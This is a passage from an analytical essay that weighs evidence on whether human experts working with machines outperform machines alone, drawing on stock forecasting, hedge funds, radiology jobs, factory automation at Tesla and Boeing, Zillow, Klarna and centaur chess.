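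Some of the AI's lead came from analysts' optimism. In the draft, the median target price was 8% too high. Analysts may be generous because their employers want business from the companies they cover, and because managers are more willing to talk to friendly analysts. Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict and remove these biases. In the published version, this raised the analysts' share of wins from 45.5% to 46.5%, closing about a fifth of the gap to 50%. In the draft, the same correction had closed 69% of the gap. The published figures therefore suggest that the AI's advantage came mostly from better use of information.

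Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs and retrained it. The combined system beat the AI alone in 54.8% of comparisons, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised the published study. The forecasts therefore contained useful information that the AI had not found in the public data.

In most of the pooled experiments a person made the final decision, but here the machine makes it, using past results to learn how much weight to give the analyst. The gain therefore doesn't show that an analyst would do better than the AI by adjusting its forecast.

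A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A forecaster who is slightly closer in 55% of cases and wildly wrong in the rest would be a bad choice. Cao and colleagues therefore counted extreme errors, meaning those larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. In the published version, the analyst-AI team avoided about 90% of the extreme errors that analysts made and 40% of those that the AI made.

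These percentages sound more impressive than the overall improvement, which can be calculated from the draft using its lower figures of 76.3% and 32.2%. Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of cases and the AI in 12.4%, including 2.5% in which both did. The team avoided 15.1% of the errors that both had made, and made a new extreme error in 1.3% of the cases where neither had. These figures imply that the team made extreme errors in about 9.9% of cases. That is a fifth fewer than the AI alone but only about a twelfth fewer than the analysts, because the team avoided most of the analysts' large errors but repeated most of the AI's.

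Cao and colleagues, inspired by centaur chess, wrote that centaurs still had an advantage over machines, but that advantage had nearly disappeared by 2017. The stock study can't show whether analysts' contribution will fade in the same way, because its data end in 2018, before language models that can read a company's reports and interview transcripts. In the draft, the analysts' contribution grew over time, but the AI used much the same methods throughout. Researchers would need to repeat the test with newer machines to find out how long people keep contributing.

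### Hedge funds run by people and by rules

An accurate forecast makes money only if an investor buys the right shares, in the right amounts, at a reasonable cost. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the results of *discretionary* hedge funds, where people make the daily investment decisions, with those of *systematic* hedge funds, where a computer follows rules with little or no daily intervention. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy people and institutions. The paper used returns from June 1996 to December 2014 in a database of more than 9,000 of them.

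Harvey and colleagues classed a fund as systematic if its written description contained any of six words or parts of words, such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical", and as discretionary if it contained none. They also separated equity funds, which trade shares, from macro funds, which bet on broader movements in markets such as currencies, bonds and commodities.

Raw returns are a poor measure of skill, because a fund can earn more simply by taking more risk. If shares rise by 8% in a year, a manager who puts half the fund in an index of all shares and keeps the rest in cash will make about 4% without any skill. To allow for this, Harvey and colleagues fitted the equation

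fund return = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + error.

Each F is the return on a simple strategy that was already well known in 1996, such as holding shares, holding government bonds or buying shares that have recently gone up. Each β measures how closely the fund followed that strategy. α (alpha) is the average return that these strategies don't explain.

Returns in the table are annual, after fees and above the short-term interest rate. The last column is alpha divided by its volatility, which shows how much unexplained return a group earned per unit of unexplained risk.

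| Type of fund | Raw return | Alpha | Volatility of the unexplained return | Alpha divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Human-run equity funds earned about 1.2 percentage points a year more than automated ones before adjustment for returns from well-known investment strategies. Nearly all of the gap came from those strategies, above all from holding more shares while the market rose. The difference in alpha, the return left after the adjustment, was only 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

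Among macro funds, the automated ones had an alpha 3.28 percentage points higher, but this could be chance (t = 1.66; the usual threshold is about 2). If the gap and its variability stayed the same, reaching that threshold would take about 27 years of data, and Harvey and colleagues had less than 19.

The macro result also depends on a debatable adjustment. Automated macro funds tended to do well when share prices moved sharply, as insurance against such moves would. That kind of insurance lost money over the period, so the equation raises the alpha of funds that provided it. This added 3.21 points a year to the alpha of the automated macro funds and 1.28 to that of the human-run ones, which accounts for more than half the gap between them.

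All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but their conclusion is fairly cautious. They argue that investors have no good reason to avoid automated funds, but they don't claim that these funds are better.

The choice of fund mattered much more than whether a person or a computer ran it. Within each of the four types, a fund at the 75th percentile earned 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. The returns of human-run and automated funds of the same type had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9, so they may have been making many of the same investments.

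The study compares two kinds of organisation that use people and computers in different proportions. People design the rules of a systematic fund and can change them, and many discretionary managers now use machine learning, so the study doesn't provide separate scores for a machine alone and a human-machine team. Neither kind of fund had a clear lead over those 18 years, so there was no lead for people to regain.

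### Funds that are missing from the record

Hedge funds generally choose whether to report their returns to a database, which can distort any comparison. Suppose 100 funds earn an average of 5% in a year, and the 20 worst, which lost an average of 15%, then close. If the database drops the closed funds, its average return for that year rises to 10%.

*Backfilling* has a similar effect. A company might start several small funds, wait three years, and report only the most successful to a database, along with its earlier returns. This could inflate the reported returns of automated funds more than those of human-run ones, because trying out a dozen programs is cheaper than employing a dozen managers.

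Harvey and colleagues tried to deal with both problems by excluding returns from before a fund joined the database and including funds that had since closed. They also used data only from 1996 onward because many researchers consider earlier records unreliable. But their figures on individual funds cover only those with at least 36 months of data, which leaves out funds that failed quickly.

Other gaps are harder to fix. A collapsing fund may stop reporting before its worst month, while a very successful fund that is closed to new investors has little reason to report at all. The record can therefore lack both the best and the worst results. This matters most for the comparison between people and machines if automated funds are more or less likely to go missing than funds run by people.

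### Heavy losses at automated funds

Headlines about people outperforming machines tend to follow bad periods for automated funds. The most dramatic of these periods was the second week of August 2007. Many funds that traded American shares by similar rules lost heavily for three days and then recovered much of the loss on the fourth, while the market as a whole ended the week slightly higher. Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one fund that had lost roughly 30% in a week.

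The usual explanation is that a large fund sold its holdings quickly to raise cash. This pushed down the prices of shares that other funds had bought using similar rules, and their losses forced some of them to sell too. The programs had not become worse at judging companies. A human override could easily have made things worse, because a manager who cut the fund's positions on the third day would have locked in the losses and missed the rebound.

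The losses from 2018 to 2020 came more slowly. Many automated funds buy shares that look cheap compared with a company's profits or assets, and bet against expensive ones. For most of that period, expensive technology shares kept rising. Cheap shares did much better in 2021 and 2022, which helped many of these funds recover.

Human-run funds that held a lot of technology shares did better than these automated funds during those losses. But investors could have earned much of that return by buying a technology index, and Harvey and colleagues' adjustment is meant to remove this kind of gain. Returns also varied greatly among automated funds. In 2020, Renaissance Technologies' main fund for outside investors lost about 19%, while its Medallion fund, also automated but open only to employees and a few others, reportedly gained 76%.

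Automated share funds had another bad spell in June and July 2025, when speculative shares that many of them had bet against rose. Two months of returns are very weak evidence of skill. The figures from Harvey and colleagues imply that the adjusted returns of human-run and automated equity funds typically differed by about 4.3 percentage points in a single year and by about 1.8 points over two months, even though their long-run averages were almost the same.

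Automated equity funds lost money in August 2007, but those losses did not mark the start of a human lead, since the automated funds still matched human-run ones over the full 18-year period that Harvey and colleagues studied, which included that month.

### Why profitable methods stop working

Copying can remove a trading method's profit. Suppose a share is priced at $49, a program correctly estimates that it is worth $50, and buying and selling it costs 20 cents. The program can make 80 cents a share. If rivals find the same method, they will also buy the share, which might raise the price to $49.80. The program's estimate would still be correct, but there would be no profit left after costs.

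David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this by examining how stock-picking methods performed after academics published them. Fortune (2012) reported their early results, which covered 82 characteristics that earlier research had used to pick shares. Picking shares by these characteristics became about 35% less profitable after publication. McLean attributed the drop to investors reading the papers and trading on them, which moved prices closer to where they should have been.

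Luck is another possible cause. Researchers who try hundreds of patterns will find some that worked in the past by chance, and those will fade whether or not anyone copies them. The final version of McLean and Pontiff's paper, published in 2016 and covering 97 characteristics, helps separate luck from copying. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, when few investors would have known about the method, and 58% lower after publication. Luck in the original data can explain at most the first 26 points, which leaves about 32 for investors who learned of the method from the research.

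Competitors in markets, unlike a frozen Go program, adapt constantly, and many of them are machines. If a human trader finds a profitable method, a computer can copy it. When an automated fund's profits fall, the money may have gone to other automated funds or to ordinary investors who now pay fairer prices, so the fall is not evidence that human traders have caught up.

How quickly a method fades depends partly on how easy it is to copy. In McLean and Pontiff's early results, the decline was steepest for methods involving large companies whose shares are easy to trade. The analysts who competed with the AI did best on small companies whose shares are hard to trade. Their advantage there may last longer because trading costs leave rivals less to gain from copying it, but those costs also make it harder for anyone to profit from the better forecasts.

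## Employment and company records

Employment figures and company announcements are even weaker evidence than a fund's returns of whether people or machines do a task better, but they show whether employers acted on a machine's success or failure. Accuracy tests don't measure that.

### Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, saying it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, he allowed ten years at most and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

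The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could diagnose disease from images, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how many scans doctors order and who may sign a report. Gans and his co-authors later listed five jobs that would remain for people in medical imaging, at least for a while. One was overriding the machine when they had information it lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

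In an email quoted in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists working with AI to interpret most medical images within a few years. Even the narrower prediction has only partly come true, since AI now matches radiologists at picking out suspicious mammograms but not at every kind of scan.

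### American radiologists since 2016

Several organisations count American radiologists, but they cover different groups. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports a study of all practising radiologists. The American College of Radiology, the profession's main US association, gives figures for those affiliated with medical practices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) surveys employers, so it leaves out the self-employed and partners in many private practices.

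| Measure | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists, 2010 to 2022 | up about 12%, to 38,306 | Radiology Business |
| Radiologists in medical practices, 2014 to 2023 | up 17.3% | American College of Radiology |
| Radiologists on employers' payrolls, May 2023 to May 2025 | down 16%, from 31,960 to 26,770 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year, 2014 to 2022 | up from 1.1% to 2.5% | American College of Radiology |
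| Radiology caseload, 2018 to early 2025 | up 25% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The fall in payroll employment is hard to explain. The true figure for 2023 was probably between about 28,700 and 35,200, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall unless the 2025 estimate is much less precise. The survey also misses many radiologists. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* gives 37,482 enrolled with Medicare in 2023, about 5,500 more than the Bureau estimated for that year. The larger counts end in 2022 or 2023, so they can't rule out a recent decline.

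Pay has risen, though, and vacancies are still common, which suggests that employers have not started to need fewer radiologists. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The Bureau's average is much lower, at $381,530, but it also rose, by about 8% in two years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. In a 2023 survey described in Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, about 69% of radiologists said their organisation was short of staff.

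The rise in pay looks smaller over a longer period. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. This figure probably comes from the same kind of survey, one year earlier. American consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so radiologists' real income grew by roughly a tenth. Rula, who directs a research institute linked to the College, writes that radiologists are being paid less, but she seems to mean per scan. Radiologists can earn more in total by reading more scans.

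Some of the shortage comes from the slow supply of new radiologists. Hospitals kept training them despite Hinton's advice and offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, but training takes five or six years. If 2.5% of about 38,000 radiologists leave each year, roughly 950 new entrants only replace them, and the workforce grows by perhaps 250 people, or less than 1%. When demand rises faster than that, employers compete for the same radiologists, so pay rises and jobs go unfilled.

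Hinton's prediction was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, but articles about radiology's survival sometimes use figures for technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a repost of a CNN story, gives an official forecast of 5% growth in "radiology" employment by 2034, which also appears to be for technologists.

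### Why hospitals still want radiologists

One common explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also plan scans, advise other doctors, teach, and sometimes talk to patients or carry out procedures. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

If AI took over all of that interpretation, a department with the same number of patients would still need 64% of its radiologists' hours, and it would need about 56% more patients to keep everyone fully employed. The other tasks therefore limit how many jobs AI could remove, but they don't explain why the number of radiologists went up. Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that doctors spend the time they save on their other work. Hospitals would have to be willing to pay for that extra work.

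The 36% figure also doesn't apply to every radiologist. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for other tasks. If those other tasks protect radiologists' jobs, the radiologists who mostly read scans should be the first to lose work. Repeating the 2012 study in hospitals with and without AI would show whether radiologists now spend less of their time on images.

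Growing demand for imaging, which has causes unrelated to AI, explains the increase in jobs more directly. Americans are getting older, and people over 65 have at least twice as much imaging as the rest of the population, according to Issue Number One, a journalism-school publication. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits, or because a scan is faster than a full examination in a busy emergency department.

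AI itself could also have raised demand by making scans quicker or cheaper. Something similar may have happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change. Mousa reports that imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and that no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanners were also getting faster in those years, so digital images don't explain all of these increases.

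AI could have had the same effect only if it saved a lot of work, and the figures suggest it saved a modest amount at most. If the 25% rise in caseload is a national total, and the number of radiologists kept growing at its earlier rate of 1% to 2% a year, each radiologist was handling about 12% to 18% more cases by early 2025 than in 2018. Even if AI accounted for that whole increase, it would have cut the labour needed for each case by only 10% to 15%. Some of the increase probably came from radiologists working harder, since many describe their workplaces as understaffed.

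A third explanation is that payment rules and the law require a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers also refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately, but the article argues that AI isn't ready for this.

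These rules can explain why hospitals still assign a radiologist to every scan, but not why they are short of radiologists. If AI halved the time a doctor needed for each report, a hospital could still have a doctor sign every one with half the reading hours. The law could be the main thing protecting jobs only if AI were good enough to work alone but saved little time when working with a doctor. That is possible in mammography, where much of the time saved comes from exams that no radiologist reads.

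Workplaces where software is already allowed to work alone would provide a test. American regulators allow a program called IDx-DR to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. It is approved only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this eye damage, and it refers patients to an eye specialist if their photographs aren't clear enough. Researchers could compare how many hours specialists spend on these photographs in clinics that use the program and in similar clinics that don't.

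The remaining explanation is that the software does too little. Most approved programs look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the programs are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these account for a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers didn't use. Among programs approved in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

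The number of AI products is a poor measure of how much work they do. By early 2026 the US regulator had approved 1,041 AI devices for radiology, but Issue Number One reports that only around 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025. One radiologist, Andrew Moriarity, said that it added to his work because he had to check its output. But at the Mayo Clinic, a tool that measures kidney volume saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each exam. The clinic has built many such tools, yet its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, though such a famous hospital may have grown at the expense of others.

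Growth in scans best explains why the number of radiologists rose, and the software's narrowness best explains why AI did so little to offset it. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert interviewed in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, says the people who made such predictions understood computer vision but not radiology. Narrow software may also be the most temporary of the four barriers, since general-purpose models can already attempt almost any kind of scan. If those models become reliable, the payment rules will matter much more than they have so far.

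National head counts can't separate these explanations. That would take records from many hospitals showing when each adopted AI and for which scans, how many scans it did, and how many hours its radiologists spent reading them and doing other work. If narrow software is the main barrier, reading hours per scan should fall for the conditions it covers and stay the same for others. If AI is increasing demand for scans, the number of scans should rise fastest where reading time or waiting time has fallen. If payment rules are decisive, hospitals should cut reading hours sharply when an insurer drops the requirement for a doctor.

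Without such detail, a head count can be misleading, as in paediatric radiology. Between 2016 and 2023 the number of American specialists fell from 2,190 to 2,032 while the total number of radiologists grew. AI is an unlikely cause, though someone looking only at those figures might suspect it. The data used to train medical AI contain relatively few children, so this should be one of the last specialties in which AI replaces anyone.

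### Tesla and Boeing

Hospitals never replaced their radiologists with AI, but some manufacturers tried to replace workers with automation and later reversed the decision.

In 2017 Tesla began making its Model 3 in Fremont, California, planning to automate much more of the final assembly than is usual in the industry. A complicated network of conveyor belts was supposed to bring parts to the line, but it never worked properly, and Tesla removed it. Production fell months behind. In April 2018 the chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation his mistake and wrote that "Humans are underrated". The next month Tesla told shareholders that it had automated too many processes too soon. It was going back to manual or partly manual work in some places until it could get full automation working.

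Tesla also put up a second assembly line, with far less automation, in a large tent outside the factory. In the last week of June 2018 the company reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week, and about a fifth of them came from the tent. Tesla said the cars built there were as good as those from the main line. This is unusually close to a side-by-side comparison, although Tesla didn't publish defects or labor hours per car for each line.

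Tesla's retreat from automation was limited from the start. Robots kept doing most of the welding, and the company described the manual work as temporary. In 2023 it presented a new way of building cars in separate sections, so that more people and more robots could work on each car at once.

Boeing also spent about six years trying to get pairs of robots to join the fuselage panels of its 777 airliner, with one robot outside and the other inside. They were meant to drill the holes and insert tens of thousands of fasteners, a job mechanics had done by hand. The pairs had trouble staying synchronised, and mechanics had to finish or redo much of the robots' work. In late 2019 the Seattle Times reported that Boeing had given up on the robots.

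Mechanics went back to inserting the fasteners, but Boeing used "flex tracks" for the drilling. These are simpler machines that move along rails attached to the fuselage. The company said this method was more reliable and needed less rework. The new process was less automated than the one it replaced, but still more automated than the original, in which mechanics did both jobs.

In both factories, the machines had trouble with parts that were flexible or slightly out of place, which people handle easily. These failures came from particular designs and don't show that robots can't do the work. Neither company showed that its robots had ever been better than its workers, so these cases were not strict reversals.

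### Zillow

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018. Software, with help from staff, estimated what each house would sell for a few months later. Zillow made an offer, made some repairs and put the house back on the market. In 2021 it bought houses faster and began using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as an opening cash offer for some houses.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought many houses for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million in the third quarter alone. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

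Zillow stopped doing this work, so people did not take it back. The company returned to its older business of advertising homes and connecting customers with estate agents, and it kept publishing the Zestimate. An error of a few per cent matters little to someone curious about the value of a house, but it can wipe out the profit of a company that buys thousands of them.

The failure also doesn't show that people would have forecast prices better, because Zillow had no human buyers working in the same cities on the same terms. Its competitor Opendoor kept buying houses with the help of algorithms and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the market turned. From 2023 Zillow referred sellers to Opendoor for cash offers, so it had mainly given up the risk of automated buying rather than the idea.

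### Klarna

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the most widely told recent case of a retreat from automation. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of about 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, and fewer of them came back with the same problem.

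In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting customer-service agents to work from home so that customers could always reach a person.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if the assistant and the agents were handling different chats. Suppose both satisfy 95% of customers with simple questions, but the assistant satisfies 40% of those with complicated problems and the agents 75%. If 90% of the assistant's chats are simple, compared with 50% of the agents', the assistant will satisfy 89.5% of its customers overall and the agents 85%. The assistant has the higher average, but giving it the agents' complicated chats would reduce satisfaction among those customers from 75% to 40%.

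Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of 700 agents. The figure was not a count of dismissed employees, and many of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors. Press accounts have made the story more dramatic. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees"; Chum, 2026) presents the figure as layoffs and reports that the company then found it needed experts for complicated cases.

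Klarna kept using its customer-service assistant when it started hiring. It gave some of the difficult conversations back to people and automated more of the rest. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the hiring began. In *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna announced another assistant, which helps customers shop through WhatsApp and iMessage. This is a different product from the customer-service system, but its launch suggests that Klarna had not lost faith in AI.

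### How often companies retreat

Press coverage can make retreats look far more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies automate a job and 50 later bring people back. If journalists write about 40% of the retreats and 1% of the other companies, they will produce 20 stories about retreats and roughly 10 about companies that kept the automation. Two-thirds of the stories will describe a retreat, although only 5% of the companies retreated. Old retreats also stay in the news. Chum's article, for example, came out more than a year after Klarna changed its policy.

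Some retreats from automation get no press coverage. A company that drops a disappointing trial has no reason to announce it, and may never have disclosed the trial.

Surveys often don't measure whether human experts regained an edge. The software company Orgvue reported in 2025 that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made staff redundant because of AI. Of the leaders who had done so, 55% (about a fifth of everyone surveyed) thought they had made some wrong decisions about the redundancies. But a manager can regret dismissing the wrong people, or dismissing them too early, and still keep the AI. Orgvue also sells workforce-planning tools, so it benefits if companies worry about such decisions.

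The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer-service staff sharply because of AI would abandon those plans by 2027. This forecast is about plans, and a company that drops a plan to replace its agents hasn't withdrawn any automation. A company that cuts 20% of its agents after planning to cut 60% has still automated a good deal.

The International Federation of Robotics estimates that factories were using about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, and that they installed more than twice as many that year as in 2014. Tesla and Boeing were therefore not part of a general move away from robots. But the Federation calculates the number in use by assuming that each robot works for 12 years, so even this dataset can't be used to count the factories that retreated from automation. A robot scrapped after 18 months stays in the total for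 another decade.

A proper count would start with a list of automation projects drawn up before their outcomes were known. Researchers would then check each project after one, three and five years, and record how much of the work the machine did, how many people did the rest, and how many errors the machine and the people each made.

### Stated reasons for automating and retreating

Companies have reasons to exaggerate what AI does for them. Investors tend to like companies that need fewer staff, and Klarna was preparing to go public when it published its first figures. Some technology companies, including Snap and Block, have given AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, which is a more flattering explanation than overhiring or lost sales.

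When a company exaggerates the role of AI in layoffs, later hiring can be mistaken for a retreat from automation. Suppose a company dismisses 500 people because business is poor but says that AI will do their work. Two years later business improves and it hires 300. Journalists may report that the AI failed, although it had never done the work. The hiring would look the same in employment records if the AI had taken over the work and then disappointed customers.

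The reasons companies give for retreating deserve the same caution. It is easier for a company to say that customers prefer to talk to a person than that its system gave wrong answers, and easier to admit a shortage of parts or skills than a bad forecast. In October 2021, Zillow said it had paused buying houses because it had too few workers to inspect, renovate and resell them. About two weeks later, in November, it told shareholders that it couldn't predict house prices well enough.

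## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI capability

Company records rarely show when a machine became good enough to do a job alone, which is what forecasters most want to know. Tournaments, weather archives and clinical studies give better dates. The table lists when the machine alone caught up with unaided experts on each task and when adding a person stopped improving the machine's results.

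| Task | Machine matched experts | Team stopped beating the machine | What ended the plateau | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, about 90 minutes a side | 1997–2006 | 2014–2017 | No plateau; engines improved steadily | Closed |
| Chess, days per move | Unknown | Unknown, because almost every game is a draw | No plateau in engines, but scores have hit a ceiling | Can't be settled from results |
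| Go | 2016–2017 | No records of teams | Deep learning and self-play | Closed for ordinary play, running for exploits |
| Heavy rain, one to three days ahead | No unaided experts to compare | By 2012 | No plateau; averaging and bias correction caught up | Closed for average accuracy |
| Hurricane tracks | No unaided experts to compare | 2025 | No plateau; a learned model moved ahead | Running, after two seasons |
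| Hurricane wind speed | No unaided experts to compare | About level in 2025 and 2026 | – | Running |
| Screening mammograms | 2021–2022 | Not by 2022 | Deep learning | Running |
| Share-price targets | 2001, in a test run years later | Not by 2018 | – | Data end in 2018 |

Only chess has a measured date in both columns, and even there the length of the team phase depends on how its start and end are defined. It is eight years if counted from the last major match between a leading player and a program, in 2006, to the first signs that centaurs had lost their advantage, in 2014. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, counts 23 years, from Deep Blue's win in 1997 to 2020, when draws had become the most likely result.

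### Why a median would mislead

The length of the phase can be estimated at least roughly for four of the tasks: 20 years for chess (1997 to 2017), one year for Go (a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen), at least one year for mammograms and at least 17 years for share prices. The median is nine years if the two unfinished phases are counted at their minimum lengths.

That is too low, because an unfinished phase will turn out longer than it looks today. The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts an unfinished phase only for the years it has been observed. All four phases lasted up to year one, when Go's ended, so the estimated chance of a phase lasting longer than that is 3/4. By year 20 only chess is still under observation, and its phase ends then, so the chance drops to zero. The median is the year when the chance first falls below one half, which is now year 20. With the eight-year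 figure for chess, the chance falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 at year eight, so the median is eight years.

Even four finished cases would be a very small sample. Each has a one-in-two chance of being longer than the true median, so the chance that all four fall on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. A forecaster could be 87.5% confident only that the true median lies between the shortest and longest cases, which are one year and 20 years. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't, because deep learning transformed both Go and mammography within a few years.

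Selection distorts the figure further. Suppose ten fields have a team phase of one year and ten have a team phase of ten years, and researchers test each field once every five years. They will catch all the long phases but only about two of the short ones. The true average is 5.5 years, but the average of the phases they record is 8.5. Recent cases lower the recorded average, since a phase that began in 2021 can't yet have lasted ten years, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

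### Whether new methods end plateaus

A plateau may be caused by the method rather than the task. In that case, performance stays flat until someone finds a better method, and the length of the plateau is a poor predictor of what happens next.

In mammography, the older detection software gave radiologists no measurable help after a decade of use, but deep-learning software found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did. Computing power and the supply of digital images also grew in those years, but the older method couldn't have benefited much from either.

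Go is another example. *The New Chess World Champion*, a December 2014 post on a computer science blog, noted that people were barely holding off computers at shogi (Japanese chess) but still had "some breathing room at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 15 months later.

Chess is an exception because neural networks came too late to explain why centaurs (teams of humans and engines) lost their advantage in freestyle games. Engines with hand-written rules kept getting stronger, and by 2017 centaurs had lost nearly all of their advantage in 90-minute games. DeepMind announced its self-taught chess program AlphaZero that December, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. Neural networks may have ended the human role in correspondence chess, as Edwards believes.

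*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a July 2014 game in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the six-year-old engine Rybka 3, lost to Stockfish 5 playing alone. One game proves little, but it suggests a useful way to measure a human contribution, by the number of years of machine progress it can make up for. In this game, a grandmaster's help didn't make up for six years of steady progress in chess engines.

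Conventional weather models improved throughout. Human forecasters lost their advantage in predicting heavy rain to averaging and bias correction, neither of which was new in 2012. DeepMind's hurricane model was a new method, but the best automated blends had already matched human forecasters at predicting hurricane tracks.

The pattern holds for two of the four fields. It is also easy to find in hindsight, because people notice the method that ended a plateau and forget the methods that didn't. KataGo's weakness against ring attacks is one failure to weigh against the successes. A Go program built on a different kind of network had the same weakness.

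That weakness is one of several plateaus that had not ended when last measured. Boeing gave up on its fuselage robots after six years, and the simpler machines that replaced them took over only the drilling. Automated equity funds had no clear lead over human-run ones after 18 years, probably because competitors remove any advantage that a better method brings. In correspondence chess, no method can raise the score if perfect play leads to a draw. A forecaster who expects a new method to end a plateau should therefore first ask whether a better method could raise the score at all.

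### The dispute over how long teams last

Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen both treated centaur chess as a model for work in general. Cowen wrote in *Average is Over* (2013) that a person with a computer plays better chess than the computer alone, if the person knows what they are doing. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who also write about technology and jobs, made a similar claim, as Cowen pointed out on Marginal Revolution.

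Cowen was also quick to report the contrary evidence. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes him as writing in November 2013 that the best teams had been ahead of engines in 90-minute games in about 2008, but that 2013 or 2014 "may be another story".

In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, Cowen recalled that the person in a centaur team had mostly decided which engine to trust when engines disagreed. That choice matters again because modern engines work in different ways, but a program now makes it. Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten AI systems, each based on AlphaZero and trained for a different strategy. If one got stuck, the program turned to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on positions designed to be hard for chess computers.

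This weakens a common argument that human-machine teams will last because people will still supervise and combine machines after the machines take over the work itself. Weather forecasting is a second example. Forecasters used to decide how much weight to give each model, and automated blends now do this at least as well.

Gwern drew the opposite lesson from chess in a 2018 comment that avturchin reposted. He thought the centaur era had lasted barely a decade and would have been shorter if companies had kept funding computer chess after Deep Blue. He called it irresponsible to present centaurs as a reason not to worry about technological unemployment. The repost's title adds a stronger claim that isn't in the quoted comment, that there is no chance of any useful combination of person and machine lasting more than ten years. Gwern called the two games "not very comforting precedents", which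 is a fair description given that they are only two cases.

His figure for Go, "a year at best", is a guess. It assumes that a champion such as Lee Sedol could have spotted the positions AlphaGo misjudged, and that nobody could have helped the stronger 2017 version. No tournament tested this. The ring attacks suggest that a human partner could still have helped a Go program years later, against an opponent who knew how to use them.

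The main reply to Gwern is that board games are unusual, because they have a limited set of legal moves and both players can see the whole board. A commenter called norswap argued that nobody can easily generalise from such games to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when they liked its conclusion. This is a good point about consistency, but it gives no reason to expect short team phases elsewhere. Kasparov told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that any game covers only a very limited area of human intelligence.

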